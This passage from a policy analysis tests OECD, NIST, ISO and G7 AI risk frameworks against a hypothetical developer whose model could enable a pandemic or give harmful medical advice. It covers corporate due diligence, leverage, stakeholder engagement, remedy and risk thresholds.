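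These practices are more specific than the stopping sentence, and they cover near-misses as well as incidents. A near-miss includes an event that posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of an incident, which is wider than the OECD's test of imminent harm. But the agencies define an incident by an agent's uninstructed actions, so the practices would not cover Risk A, where the model follows a person's instructions. Like the framework, they also leave the final judgement to the company's own leaders.

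Another NIST document may lead organisations to treat catastrophic risks more like ordinary entries in a risk register. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft he wrote for NIST, explains how organisations can use registers of technology risks to build a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) includes super intelligence among the technologies covered, and describes expressing their risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. In the earlier example, the pandemic ranked well below the bad medical advice once the developer counted only its own financial losses. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 7 December 2026.

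## Who must act, who is consulted and who is compensated

Any limit the hypothetical developer sets on the pandemic risk (Risk A) binds only the developer, but it trains its model on a cloud company's computers, with another firm's chips and investors' money. The OECD expects all of these companies to carry out due diligence, with duties that depend on how each is involved in the harm. It also expects companies to consult the people they might harm and to help those they have harmed.

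### Cause, contribute, directly linked

In Step 2.3, a company determines whether it causes, contributes to or is directly linked to each impact. It causes an impact if its own activities are enough to produce it, as when it pays a bribe. It contributes if its activities cause the impact in combination with those of others, or if they cause, facilitate or incentivise harm by someone else. The contribution must be substantial. A company that does neither may still be directly linked to an impact if a business partner's conduct connects the harm to the company's operations, products or services. A direct link does not require a contract. In the OECD's 2018 example, a company can be directly linked to child labour at a cobalt mine several suppliers away.

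| Involvement | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Cease the activity or prevent the impact | Provide remedy |
| Contributes | Cease or prevent the contribution, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk | Remedy its own contribution |
| Directly linked | Use leverage so that the partner prevents or mitigates the impact | Use leverage so that the partner provides remedy |

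The AI guidance illustrates these categories with invented companies. Company V trains a generative model on its users' private data, and the model leaks the data in its answers, so V causes harm to privacy. Company X built the monitoring system in the earlier warehouse scenario and sold it to a company with a reported record of union busting. The OECD concludes that X contributes to the dismissal of suspected union organisers because the system's intended use was likely to be harmful, its design had too few safeguards and the customer's record made harm more likely.

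In the data-labelling scenario, Company Y buys pictures of skin cancer from the supplier whose workers' mental health has suffered. Y is directly linked to that harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm.

In a variant of the surveillance case, an academic institution obtains X's system for a productivity study, then also uses it to monitor its staff without their informed consent. X has not substantially facilitated this harm, because the stated purpose was harmless and X could not have foreseen that this customer was high-risk.

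Before the 2023 revision of the MNE Guidelines, BIAC (2022) objected that governments had not specified how the three categories would apply to technology. The scenarios partly answer that objection, but none of them involves a customer turning a general-purpose product into a weapon, as happens in Risk A.

### Involvement in the pandemic

The person who releases the pathogen causes the pandemic, since the developer's activities would not be enough on their own. It is harder to say whether the developer contributes. If its compliance officer reasoned from the example of the academic institution, they would conclude that it does not, because the developer intends the chat assistant for harmless purposes and there is no sign that this customer is dangerous.

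The OECD's 2018 guidance supports the opposite conclusion. It suggests considering how much the company's activity increased the risk, how far the company could or should have known about the risk, and how much the company reduced it. A developer with the worrying test results from the earlier example knows that its model increases the risk, so only its safeguards count in its favour.

The 2018 factors are the better guide here, because the academic scenario depends on what X could foresee about one customer. The chat assistant has millions of users, and its developer can foresee that one of them might try to make a pathogen without knowing which one.

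The developer could also argue that it only creates the general conditions in which harm is possible, which the OECD does not normally treat as contributing to harm. That argument would work for the publisher of a biology textbook, and for the developer if tests showed that its model helped no more than a textbook does. Avoiding tests would not help the developer much, because the 2018 factors include what it should have known.

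If a determined person got past strong, well-tested safeguards, the developer might be only directly linked to the pandemic, or not involved at all. A direct link arises through a business relationship, and the customers and suppliers in the OECD's scenarios are all organisations. An individual subscriber fits the idea of a business relationship less well.

The cloud provider would probably start out as directly linked to the harm rather than contributing to it, because it only supplies something the model needs, as the electricity company does. Like Company Y, it could become a contributor if it learned of the test results and renewed the contract without asking for changes. If it also sold access to the model on its own platform, it would be deploying the model and would need to apply the same tests to itself as the developer does.

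An investor would also normally be directly linked to the harm, but could contribute to it through its votes. The OECD's 2018 examples of contribution include a private equity investor that sits on the board of a steel plant and votes against costly equipment to treat its run-off, which then pollutes a community's drinking water. An investor that voted to launch the model before its biological safeguards worked would be in a similar position.

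The Thun Group of Banks proposed a narrower test based on a bank's "proximity" to the harm, which would depend on the type of financial product. In a letter, John Ruggie (2017), who wrote the UN Guiding Principles, rejected this because the term has no basis in either the principles or the MNE Guidelines. He also criticised a draft of the OECD's guidance for using "significant" to decide what counts as a contribution. The final text uses "substantial".

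### Leverage and control points

Leverage is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. The OECD suggests writing expectations into contracts, linking future orders to good conduct and warning a partner that the relationship may end. After a sale, a company can restrict services that the AI system needs, such as updates, customer support or servers. The cloud provider therefore has a lot of leverage over the developer. It could make outside biological testing a condition of the contract and stop running the model if the developer refused.

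A company with thousands of business partners cannot check them all, so the OECD recommends concentrating on "control points", the few companies that deal with many others in the value chain and that regulators and auditors already examine or soon will. Its AI examples are semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build) and very large online platforms. Confirming that a control point carries out due diligence gives a company "some comfort" without a detailed check of everyone else.

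The OECD also discusses control points in its 2018 guidance, explaining that these companies tend to know more about the upper supply chain than companies closer to consumers do. For example, a phone maker that checks a smelter learns something about the mines that supply the smelter.

The idea only partly applies to AI. A chip maker may sell to most frontier developers, which gives it leverage, but it cannot see what information about pathogens a customer's model can provide. The developer of a foundation model can find out, but in Risk A that developer is the source of the danger. If a hundred hospitals rely on its due diligence, they all depend on one company's judgement of its own product.

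When leverage fails, a company can disengage by ending the relationship. The OECD treats this as a last resort, for when attempts at mitigation have failed, when mitigation is not feasible, or when the harm is severe enough to warrant it. The company should also consider the harm leaving would do. According to the 2018 text, disengagement may be appropriate when a company identifies a severe risk and the partner doesn't act immediately. A cloud provider concerned about Risk A would therefore not have to spend years on failed talks before disengaging.

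The OECD also observed in 2018 that leverage often works only if the company could really leave. Yet in its AI guidance it concedes that some suppliers, such as semiconductor manufacturers and developers of general-purpose AI, are "difficult or impossible to disengage from". These are also two of its three examples of control points, so customers are supposed to put pressure on the companies they are least able to leave.

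A company that cannot end a business relationship should report the situation internally, keep monitoring the partner and reconsider when circumstances change. It may also want to explain publicly why it is staying. This advice is reasonable for a hospital that depends on the model, but it does very little to prevent a pandemic.

The developer's suppliers have more power because it cannot train a model without chips and computing capacity. But if one cloud provider drops the developer, a competitor may take it on. The threat of being dropped would be much stronger if the main providers all set the same safety condition, but competitors that agree on terms have to consider competition law. The OECD advises them to be open about such arrangements and to consult competition authorities if in doubt. It also quotes the MNE Guidelines, which state that credible initiatives on responsible business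 conduct do not typically breach competition law.

### What investors can do

Box 2.16 covers investors separately. Annual venture capital investment in AI rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024, according to the OECD, and AI accounted for 56% of all venture capital by the third quarter of 2025. The suggested first steps are to include adverse impacts in portfolio risk assessments, talk to stakeholders, and question companies about their due diligence. Investors can also coordinate and sign public pledges. If necessary, they can file shareholder resolutions, and if other methods fail, they can vote against board members or sell their stake and say publicly why.

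An investor could follow the first of these steps and still overlook Risk A. Suppose a fund owns 5% of the developer, which in the earlier invented example is worth $50 billion. A pandemic would wipe out the fund's $2.5 billion stake, but at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 the expected loss is only $250,000 a year. That is too small to affect most investment decisions. The fund would have to assess harm to the public separately from harm to its portfolio.

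The OECD recognises that early-stage investors often have leverage because they help shape a project. But most of the forceful steps in Box 2.16 are for investors that already own shares, and none is a condition on the original investment. A fund could use the OECD's general advice on contracts to set such conditions, for example by releasing each round of money only after outside experts have tested the latest model for biological misuse.

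Some evidence suggests that investor pressure works, though the request was an easier one. Since 2022, a coalition of investors has contacted 44 of the 150 companies in a digital inclusion benchmark, focusing on those without public AI principles. The OECD reports that this helped push 14 more companies to announce principles, bringing the total to 47. Publishing principles takes little effort, and a developer could do it without changing any safeguards.

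### Who speaks for everyone

When companies cannot consult all their stakeholders, the OECD recommends that they prioritize the people "most likely to be affected" and make special efforts to reach the most vulnerable. For the bad medical advice (Risk B), that means patients, especially those with no doctor to correct the model. For Risk A, the recommendation doesn't point to any particular group, because a pandemic could reach anyone but is unlikely to affect any given person this year.

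In 2018, the OECD suggested that companies could prioritise the "most severely impacted or potentially impacted" stakeholders, a test that suits Risk A much better. The change in wording may be accidental, but it has the same effect as leaving out the severity rule: the AI guidance gives less weight to severity than the 2018 text does.

The 2018 text also recognises that for collective harms, such as corruption and greenhouse gas emissions, a company may be unable to engage with everyone affected. It suggests turning to credible representatives or proxy organisations, such as NGOs and representative public bodies. A pandemic is a collective harm, so the developer could use proxies for Risk A.

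The developer would still have to choose the proxies, and it might choose ones who will criticise it only mildly. None of the candidates is ideal either. A health ministry answers to voters, but only in one country. An NGO that works on biological weapons may understand the danger better than the ministry, but it is unelected. A virologist can judge whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory, but the OECD treats consulting experts as separate from engaging stakeholders.

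A reasonable arrangement might be a panel of public health officials and civil society groups from several regions, including countries with weak hospitals, advised by scientists. The panel could consider each new model once, rather than every product built on it, because Risk A depends on what the model can do. This would fit the OECD guidance, which allows very large companies to engage at a higher level and apply what they learn to individual products.

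Deciding what to tell the panel is harder. The OECD wants stakeholders to have complete information, but a full public account of which laboratory steps the model explains best would help someone trying to misuse it. In its advice on public communication, the OECD allows for "security concerns" as well as commercial confidentiality. The developer could therefore show the details to panel members it had vetted and publish only their conclusions, though the public would then have to trust the panel.

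The developer has to listen to stakeholders and respond before it decides, but the OECD does not ask it to get their consent. A panel could not consent to the risk on behalf of 8 billion people. The developer would probably hear disagreement, because the stakeholders also include people who rely on the model for medical questions.

### Remedy after a catastrophe

Step 6 aims to restore people, where possible, to the situation they would be in if the harm had not occurred. The OECD's table of related provisions for this step has only seven rows, compared with 18 for Step 1. It has no row for the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or the Hiroshima Process code, so a developer that follows all three can't use the table to find existing work to reuse. The short table and its missing rows support the OECD's claim that its guidance adds the most on engagement and remedy. They are also as close as the guidance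 comes to the explicit list of gaps that OECD Watch wanted.

The guidance groups remedies into five kinds: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (such as an apology or a legal penalty) and guarantees of non-repetition. Several would work for Risk B. If the model's advice hurt a patient who survived, the developer could pay for treatment and lost earnings, apologise and correct the model.

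Most of them would not work for Risk A. Nothing can restore the dead, and the developer's money would soon run out. If the developer is worth $50 billion and the pandemic kills 10 million people, selling the whole company would raise at most $5,000 for each death. At the $2 million per death assumed earlier for medical advice, compensation would total $20 trillion, or 400 times the company's value. Its shares would probably be worthless by then. Survivors would also have to show that the model had made a difference, possibly by relying on one person's conversations among millions.

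After the developer goes bankrupt, the cloud provider and the investors might still have money. But the OECD does not expect companies to provide remedy themselves if they are only directly linked to a harm, meaning they did not cause or contribute to it. Such companies might supply information to investigators or use their leverage, but leverage over a bankrupt developer achieves very little.

Compensation is also a weak deterrent, because the developer can lose no more than it is worth. The OECD's 2018 guidance, however, calls prevention the primary goal of due diligence and describes remedy as a separate process that due diligence should support. OECD (2018), the recommendation with which governments adopted that guidance, likewise says that due diligence should aim to prevent harm "in the first instance". Step 6 still gives less protection against Risk A than its place in the process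 might suggest, because it applies only once the pandemic has begun.

### Earlier forms of remedy

Guarantees of non-repetition would be the most useful of the five for Risk A. The OECD's examples include terminating the system, injunctions and changes to company policy. After a pandemic, these measures could only help to prevent another. They would be far more useful after a failed attempt, for instance if the developer found that a user had spent weeks seeking instructions for a pathogen. Step 6 covers only actual impacts, so the developer would have to act voluntarily in such a case. It could promise to suspend the model after a serious near-miss until outside experts had checked the fix.

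The OECD's options do not include insurance or a fund set up in advance. Insurance would not by itself reduce the danger to the public, but it would put a price on that danger before any harm occurred. With the invented figures, covering the developer's own $50 billion would cost an average of $5 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit, and covering the full $20 trillion would cost $2 billion. The larger bill would give the developer a strong reason to improve its safeguards, if the insurer checked them and lowered the premium in response. No insurer could pay a $20 trillion claim, though, so a real policy would have a ceiling, and the premium would not reflect any harm above it.

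A fund would be more useful if it spent its money before a pandemic, for example on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines. In the OECD's terms this is closer to mitigation than to remedy, but it would help people while they could still be saved.

Norway's National Contact Point has recommended something comparable on a much smaller scale. The Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor sold its Myanmar subsidiary to a Lebanese investment company, and a research centre complained on behalf of 474 civil society organisations that Telenor had not done adequate due diligence. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), the contact point recommended in December 2025 that Telenor continue its engagement on a digital security relief mechanism. The mechanism would give financial and other support to people in Myanmar who face risks because of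 their digital footprint, so it could reach some of them before they came to harm. But a mediation session had already been cancelled because of disagreement over the mechanism, and Telenor does not have to follow the recommendation.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

Fifty-two countries now have a National Contact Point. Governments have made a binding commitment to further the effectiveness of the MNE Guidelines, as the OECD explains in the 2023 text, but companies can decline a National Contact Point's mediation and ignore its final statement.

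Contact points received 120 cases in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58 in 2020, and individuals brought 71% of them. Contact points closed 56 cases that year. They had accepted 30 of these, and seven of those 30 ended in agreement. The average concluded case took about 29 months, compared with an indicative timeline of 12 to 14 months. Contact points followed up on their recommendations in six cases during the year and found that the company had fully implemented them in two, according to the OECD.

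The OECD names no AI developer in its account of these cases, and there does not seem to be a final statement about one elsewhere. Thirteen of the new cases concerned the information and communication sector, which includes AI companies, so a complaint against a developer may already be in progress. The OECD says the contact points' role in AI cases "may continue to evolve" now that the AI guidance is available.

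The nearest precedent is a complaint about Uber, which uses algorithms to manage its drivers. An international alliance of app-based transport workers filed it with the Dutch contact point in April 2021, but the two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025, the contact point found that Uber had not met the Guidelines' standards in its due diligence on earnings, its engagement with drivers or its practices for deactivating their accounts. On deactivation, it pointed to the risks of algorithmic decision-making and alleged racial bias.

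A complaint about Risk A could take a similar route, and the complainant would not need to wait for a pandemic. A contact point can examine whether a company has done adequate due diligence, and in 2025 complainants raised the due diligence provisions more often than any others. A complaint from an NGO would probably have a better chance of acceptance than one from an individual. Among the cases closed that year, contact points had accepted 86% of those involving NGOs and 39% of those from individuals.

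The developer's home country would matter too. When a company has its headquarters in one participating country and the problem arises in another, the contact point in the headquarters country usually leads. In the past three years, only seven contact points have formally determined whether a company observed the Guidelines. China does not take part in the system, so a complaint against a Chinese developer would have to concern its operations in a participating country. According to the OECD, the French contact point handled such a case against the fashion retailer Shein and found that it had not observed several provisions.

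Delay is probably the biggest weakness of the complaint process for Risk A. By the time a contact point issued its final statement, the developer might have released several models more capable than the one in the complaint, and findings about that one would have little practical value. A complainant would do better to challenge the developer's procedures, such as whether it tests every model for biological misuse before release and who can delay a launch. Recommendations about those procedures would still apply to the next model.

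## Supplements to NIST and ISO written for catastrophic risk

The NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 31000 contain no detailed procedure for addressing biological misuse. Researchers have written supplements that go further, and NIST has produced two of its own. Most keep the structure of the general frameworks, so a company can fit them into its existing process.

### Additions to each function

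In February 2023, Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, revised their supplement to the NIST AI RMF. They thought NIST had mostly discussed catastrophic risks as a difficulty and given little detailed guidance on them. They assumed NIST lacked the resources to write more, so they drafted short passages it could adopt. Each passage had to be clear, affordable and compatible with the enterprise risk management that many companies already practise.

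Most of the additions are to the Map function. The developer lists a model's intended uses, other beneficial uses, and then misuses. Marketing and sales staff help list the beneficial uses, and security staff help list the misuses. For each misuse, the developer records whether someone would attack the AI system itself or use it to attack others, as in the pandemic (Risk A). The developer repeats the search for misuses at every major stage from planning to decommissioning, and at least once a year.

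Under Manage, the developer decides which uses to prohibit and which need extra safeguards. Under Govern, it tells users and other stakeholders which factors could lead to a catastrophe, but leaves out details that would help an attacker. The supplement has no separate guidance for Measure. It leaves that for a later profile on general-purpose AI, which was expected to need more research.

The supplement also covers human rights due diligence, which is unusual for a document about catastrophes. It refers developers to the UN Guiding Principles and includes a question about how a system could affect the right to life. It cites Principle 24 only to support starting due diligence early, and omits the principle's rule that the most severe harms should be addressed first.

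### Risks that nobody can measure

For Risk A, the most useful instructions concern what a risk assessment should include. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to look for scenarios with high consequences for society rather than concentrate on the most likely ones. Developers should not ignore "Black Swan" events, extreme events that past experience gives little reason to expect. They also should not drop a scenario because they cannot yet measure its probability or consequences, especially if it could be catastrophic, and can track it in the risk register instead.

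NIST also expects companies to document risks they cannot measure, but only those a team has already found during Map. The Berkeley supplement makes finding such risks a separate task, so the hypothetical developer would have to look for something like the pandemic even if nobody on the team had raised it.

The supplement also recommends writing down events that should trigger a new assessment, such as a safeguard that stops working as expected or much more powerful AI arriving early. This gives the owner of Risk A something to watch for between reviews, when there are no incidents to report.

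Barrett and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to check each practice, even where the risk itself could not be measured. An auditor could confirm that the developer had searched for misuses, involved its security staff and recorded the results. But a developer with weak safeguards could pass this check if its search was thorough.

### Rating a catastrophe

The supplement uses a five-level scale from NIST's guide to assessing information security risks to rate the size of a harm. "High" means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as one involving loss of life, and "very high" means several such effects. The Berkeley researchers added factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society. These include the same failure hitting several essential services at once, many dangerous uses beyond the intended one, and AI that speeds up the improvement of AI.

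The added factors help a company recognise a dangerous model, but the scale still cannot distinguish Risk A from the bad medical advice (Risk B). Fifty deaths from wrong answers would count as several severe effects, so the developer could rate Risk B "very high", the same as a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If it then used likelihood to break the tie, it would again rank the medical advice first. The supplement allows numerical estimates instead of the scale, and the developer should use them for these two risks.

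In the supplement, the researchers had recommended that NIST write a profile for general-purpose AI, and in 2023 they published one themselves. The latest edition appears to be version 1.1, from January 2025. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts both the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, ISO's guidance on managing AI risk. It is written mainly for companies that develop the largest models, and it lists nine steps as the minimum.

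One of the nine is about ranking risks. NIST asks for the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. The profile adds that companies should consider the magnitude of impacts and "not just their likelihood" when they set priorities, particularly for irreversible and catastrophic harm. This is weaker than the severity rule because it does not put magnitude first. But it applies to every kind of harm, so a developer would not first have to decide whether destroying an ecosystem violates someone's human rights.

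The profile also lists six factors that could make a model's effects severe or catastrophic, including misuse for biological and other weapons, and loss of understanding and control of an AI system. The OECD's box of high-risk uses leaves out the second, but a developer following the profile would have to consider both.

Another minimum step is for each company in the value chain to take on the risk management tasks for which it has much better information or capability than the others. Under the profile, the developer could not leave Risk A to hospitals and other customers, and should also give them risk information they could not obtain themselves.

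### NIST's two documents on misuse

NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, is a companion to the AI RMF. NIST issued the final version in July 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The profile has an entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, so a developer who works through it will find Risk A there by name, whereas a developer using only the AI RMF has to think of the pandemic without that prompt.

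The entry also affects work done before the model exists. NIST recommends that companies consider the disclosure of such information when they set policies on collecting and keeping data. For the hypothetical developer, this could mean removing some laboratory protocols from the training data. NIST also lists over-reliance on quantitative metrics among the issues to cover in plans for measuring risk, which is a useful warning for a team that plans to calculate risk by multiplying two numbers.

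But naming a risk does not determine its priority. Risk A would be listed in the register, and the developer could still rank it by multiplying its ratings.

NIST does not seem to have changed the generative AI profile since 2024. AI Era's *NIST AI 600-1*, an unofficial tracker, found it unchanged in early 2026 and criticised it for not covering AI agents. The parent framework is under revision, so the profile may need an update to match. The Berkeley researchers have already added many of its recommendations to version 1.1 of their own profile.

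The other document, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, is narrower. It is the second draft of voluntary guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that people could use for seriously harmful ends as well as useful ones. Because the draft covers only misuse, it leaves out Risk B, and everyday errors do not draw attention away from Risk A.

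According to an unofficial summary, TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the NIST draft covers threat modelling, evaluation, monitoring, response and disclosure. Threat modelling means working out who might misuse a model and how. For Risk A, the developer would first describe the person with some laboratory training, then design tests of whether the model helps someone like that. NIST addresses the draft mainly to the company that first develops a model, with some guidance for others in the supply chain.

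Critics of the July 2024 first draft mostly wanted changes to its structure and scope. *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended arranging the draft's seven objectives by the stages of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for a way to report misuse after release, a distinction between predictable risks and those that depend on context, and coverage of networks of AI systems in which misuse can spread. The AI Alliance, a coalition that favours open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft.

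The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the new version in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) but still wanted it to recommend risk thresholds. This is the most important of the criticisms for Risk A, because without a firm threshold a developer could model the threat, test for it, report the results and release the model whatever they were.

NIST does not appear to have finished the document. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of the comment period in March 2025. An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) calls the draft an active initiative as of August 2025. A developer can use the draft, but NIST may still change or abandon it.

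### Thresholds and go/no-go decisions

The Berkeley profile has more definite rules on when to stop. A developer following it should check or update all the minimum steps at each go/no-go decision, especially before a major stage or investment. The hypothetical developer would therefore have to review its evidence on biological misuse before paying for a large training run, as well as before release.

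The profile also tells developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk that take account of what society broadly regards as unacceptable, not only their own risk tolerance. Here Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's sentence on stopping when catastrophic risks are present. The sentence is harder to miss in the guidance for Map 1.5, where a company sets its tolerance, than in the original.

For frontier models, the profile suggests a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, as engineers use in other fields. Suppose a developer decides never to release a model that can guide a novice through a certain laboratory technique. With a margin, it would also hold back a model that got most of the way, because testers may have missed something a patient user would find. Like the OECD, the profile recommends scaling up in stages, with tests after each increase in size.

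The profile's thresholds may not cover Risk A. They are meant to prevent risks with a "substantial probability" of severe or catastrophic outcomes that the developer has not adequately mitigated, and few people would call 1 in 10,000 a year substantial. A developer could quote this wording to justify releasing the model, even though the expected toll in the example is 1,000 deaths a year. Letting the meaning of "substantial" depend on how many people could die would be more consistent with the profile's advice on magnitude, but the profile does not make this explicit.

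NIST's generative AI profile, by contrast, is worded too broadly. It repeats the AI RMF's sentence on when to stop development and deployment, but changes the last example of an unacceptable risk from "catastrophic risks are present" to "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording clearly covers Risk A, but read literally it also covers almost any capable model, which again leaves the developer to decide where the limit is.

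The Berkeley team argues in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, published by Tech Policy Press, that voluntary adoption is not enough and that such standards should be mandatory, with criteria for unacceptable risk and regulators able to enforce them. It is unclear whether any frontier developer follows the whole profile. The researchers have applied it retrospectively to foundation models, which shows whether the guidance is usable but not whether companies would accept its limits.

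In February 2026, they extended it with a 67-page companion for AI agents, which PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes as a response to systems that make decisions independently. The companion matters more for loss of control than for Risk A, because Risk A depends on a person asking questions.

### From a tolerance to a test score

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the methods of aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. The paper lists ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD's 2018 guidance among the documents that developers could draw on, but its own process is much more quantitative.

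It begins with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen, with a probability for each step. The developer then sets a risk tolerance, preferably as probability times severity over a period of time. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can set a maximum probability for a described scenario. One of the paper's examples is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

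Next, the developer turns the risk tolerance into two measurements. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by how often testers get past them. When the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If it can't, the developer must pause development.

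Here is how that might work for Risk A, again with invented figures. The risk model has four parts:

- Ten people a year try to use the model to make a pandemic pathogen.
- Each has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards.
- For those who do, there is a 1% chance that the model's help is enough to produce the pathogen.
- If they produce and release it, there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people.

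Multiplying these gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the 1 in 10,000 a year used earlier. Suppose the developer's tolerance is 1 in 100,000. The next table shows what the developer would need from its safeguards, first for this model and then for a successor whose help is twice as likely to be enough.

| Chance that the model's help is enough | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Yearly chance of the pandemic | Within the tolerance? |
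|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | Just |
| 2% | 1% | 1 in 50,000 | No |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1 in 100,000 | Just |

Campos and colleagues describe a three-way relationship between the developer's risk tolerance, the model's capabilities and its safeguards, in which any two determine the third. A developer that has set its tolerance and knows what the model can do can therefore work out how good the safeguards must be. They add that there are few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer may have to limit the model's capabilities instead.

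To find the test score that corresponds to 1% or 2%, the developer would ask experts which laboratory tasks a model would have to complete before they raised their estimate by that much. The developer should also watch for changes outside the company. If the number of people trying rose from ten to twenty, for example, the safeguards would have to be twice as good. The developer also needs a separate measure of how secure the model's weights are.

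A developer could do all this under ISO 31000, but it could also set its risk criteria by its own objectives and accept whatever risk remained. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and think regulators should set it. Their model is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which limits catastrophic failures of aircraft to less than one in a billion flight hours. Until regulators set a tolerance for AI, Campos and colleagues want developers to publish their own after consulting the public. They found in early 2025 that no developer had set one this way.

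The process still uses a risk register, but the row for Risk A would contain a test score, a measure of the safeguards and the level that each must reach, so the row could change from month to month even without an incident. Campos and colleagues would separate the managers responsible for risks from a chief risk officer who challenges them, and would have internal auditors report to the board.

One objection is that the result depends on numbers nobody knows. In the example, tests of the model can inform the second and third parts of the calculation, but not the fourth. If the chance that a release leads to a pandemic were 10% instead of 1%, the real risk would be ten times the tolerance even though every indicator looked satisfactory. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk below a tolerance, and that researchers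 still know too little about how AI would cause harm in practice.

Other industries show how strict a numerical tolerance might be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In the example, Risk A is exactly at the upper limit and would kill 10 million people if it occurred.

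### What ISO's standards leave open

ISO has not yet published an equivalent of these supplements. Ziosi and colleagues find that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and that ISO and IEC largely developed them before general-purpose models emerged. It is unclear whether the two bodies are working on a standard for frontier AI.

A company following ISO/IEC 42001 is expected to work out its role, such as producer, provider or customer. These roles overlap when one company trains a model and another adapts it. Suppose the software company with the homework helper retrains the developer's model on school exercises and unknowingly weakens its biological safeguards. Each company might assume that the other was responsible for testing the result. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the lack of a standard way to list such dependencies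 leaves blind spots between companies.

Ziosi and colleagues prefer to start from a different ISO document, ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014). It is for people who write safety standards, and it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. They use its approach to limit risk mitigation to measures that reduce harm, which excludes transferring or accepting a risk. This is close to the OECD's position. A frontier AI standard built on Guide 51 would treat the pandemic as harm to people from the start, whatever the developer's commercial objectives were.

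Any new standard would also have to specify what developers should compare their models with. Many now assess marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be a human expert, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide a steady rise in total risk. If each new model raised the probability of a given harm by 10% compared with the one before, every release might look acceptable, but after eight releases the probability would have more than doubled.

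## Codes and laws that treat catastrophic AI risk separately

Governments wrote rules for the companies that develop the most capable models without waiting for ISO, and the OECD AI Guidance refers to several of these rules in its tables. The two that matter most for the hypothetical developer are the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which is voluntary, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Both single out severe risks, so the pandemic (Risk A) does not have to outrank the bad medical advice (Risk B) to be included on the list.

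### The Hiroshima code

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and later that year issued a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code has 11 actions, which the OECD's tables call principles, including testing systems before release and labelling AI-generated content.

Action 1 of the G7 code covers identifying, evaluating and mitigating risks, and the G7 lists the ones that deserve particular attention. The list includes the weapons entry that the OECD used in its box of high-risk uses, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and an event that sets off a chain reaction harming up to an entire city. The chain-reaction entry is the closest the code comes to a general description of a catastrophe, but the OECD left it out of its box.

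The code does not rank these risks or set a threshold for any of them. In the preamble, the G7 does call systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights unacceptable, and tells organisations not to develop or deploy them. Unlike the OECD's sentence on stopping, this instruction applies even when harm is not imminent. But a developer could argue, as it could under the Berkeley profile, that a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance is not "substantial".

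### The reporting framework

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring the code. The OECD's answer, launched in February 2025, was a questionnaire that organisations fill in and the OECD publishes in full. OECD (2026) announced version 2.0 in May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The two versions differ considerably on severe risks:

| Subject | 2025 version | 2026 version |
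|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | How the organisation defines them, "such as unreasonable risks" | Tick boxes, including one for extra safeguards at dangerous capability thresholds |
| Thresholds | No question | How the organisation decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" |
| Wider effects | How it works with others on "systemic risks" | How it works with others on risks with "broad and potentially cascading" effects |
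| Moving to release | How it tests whether a system is fit to go beyond development | Who decides, on what evidence and with which safeguards |

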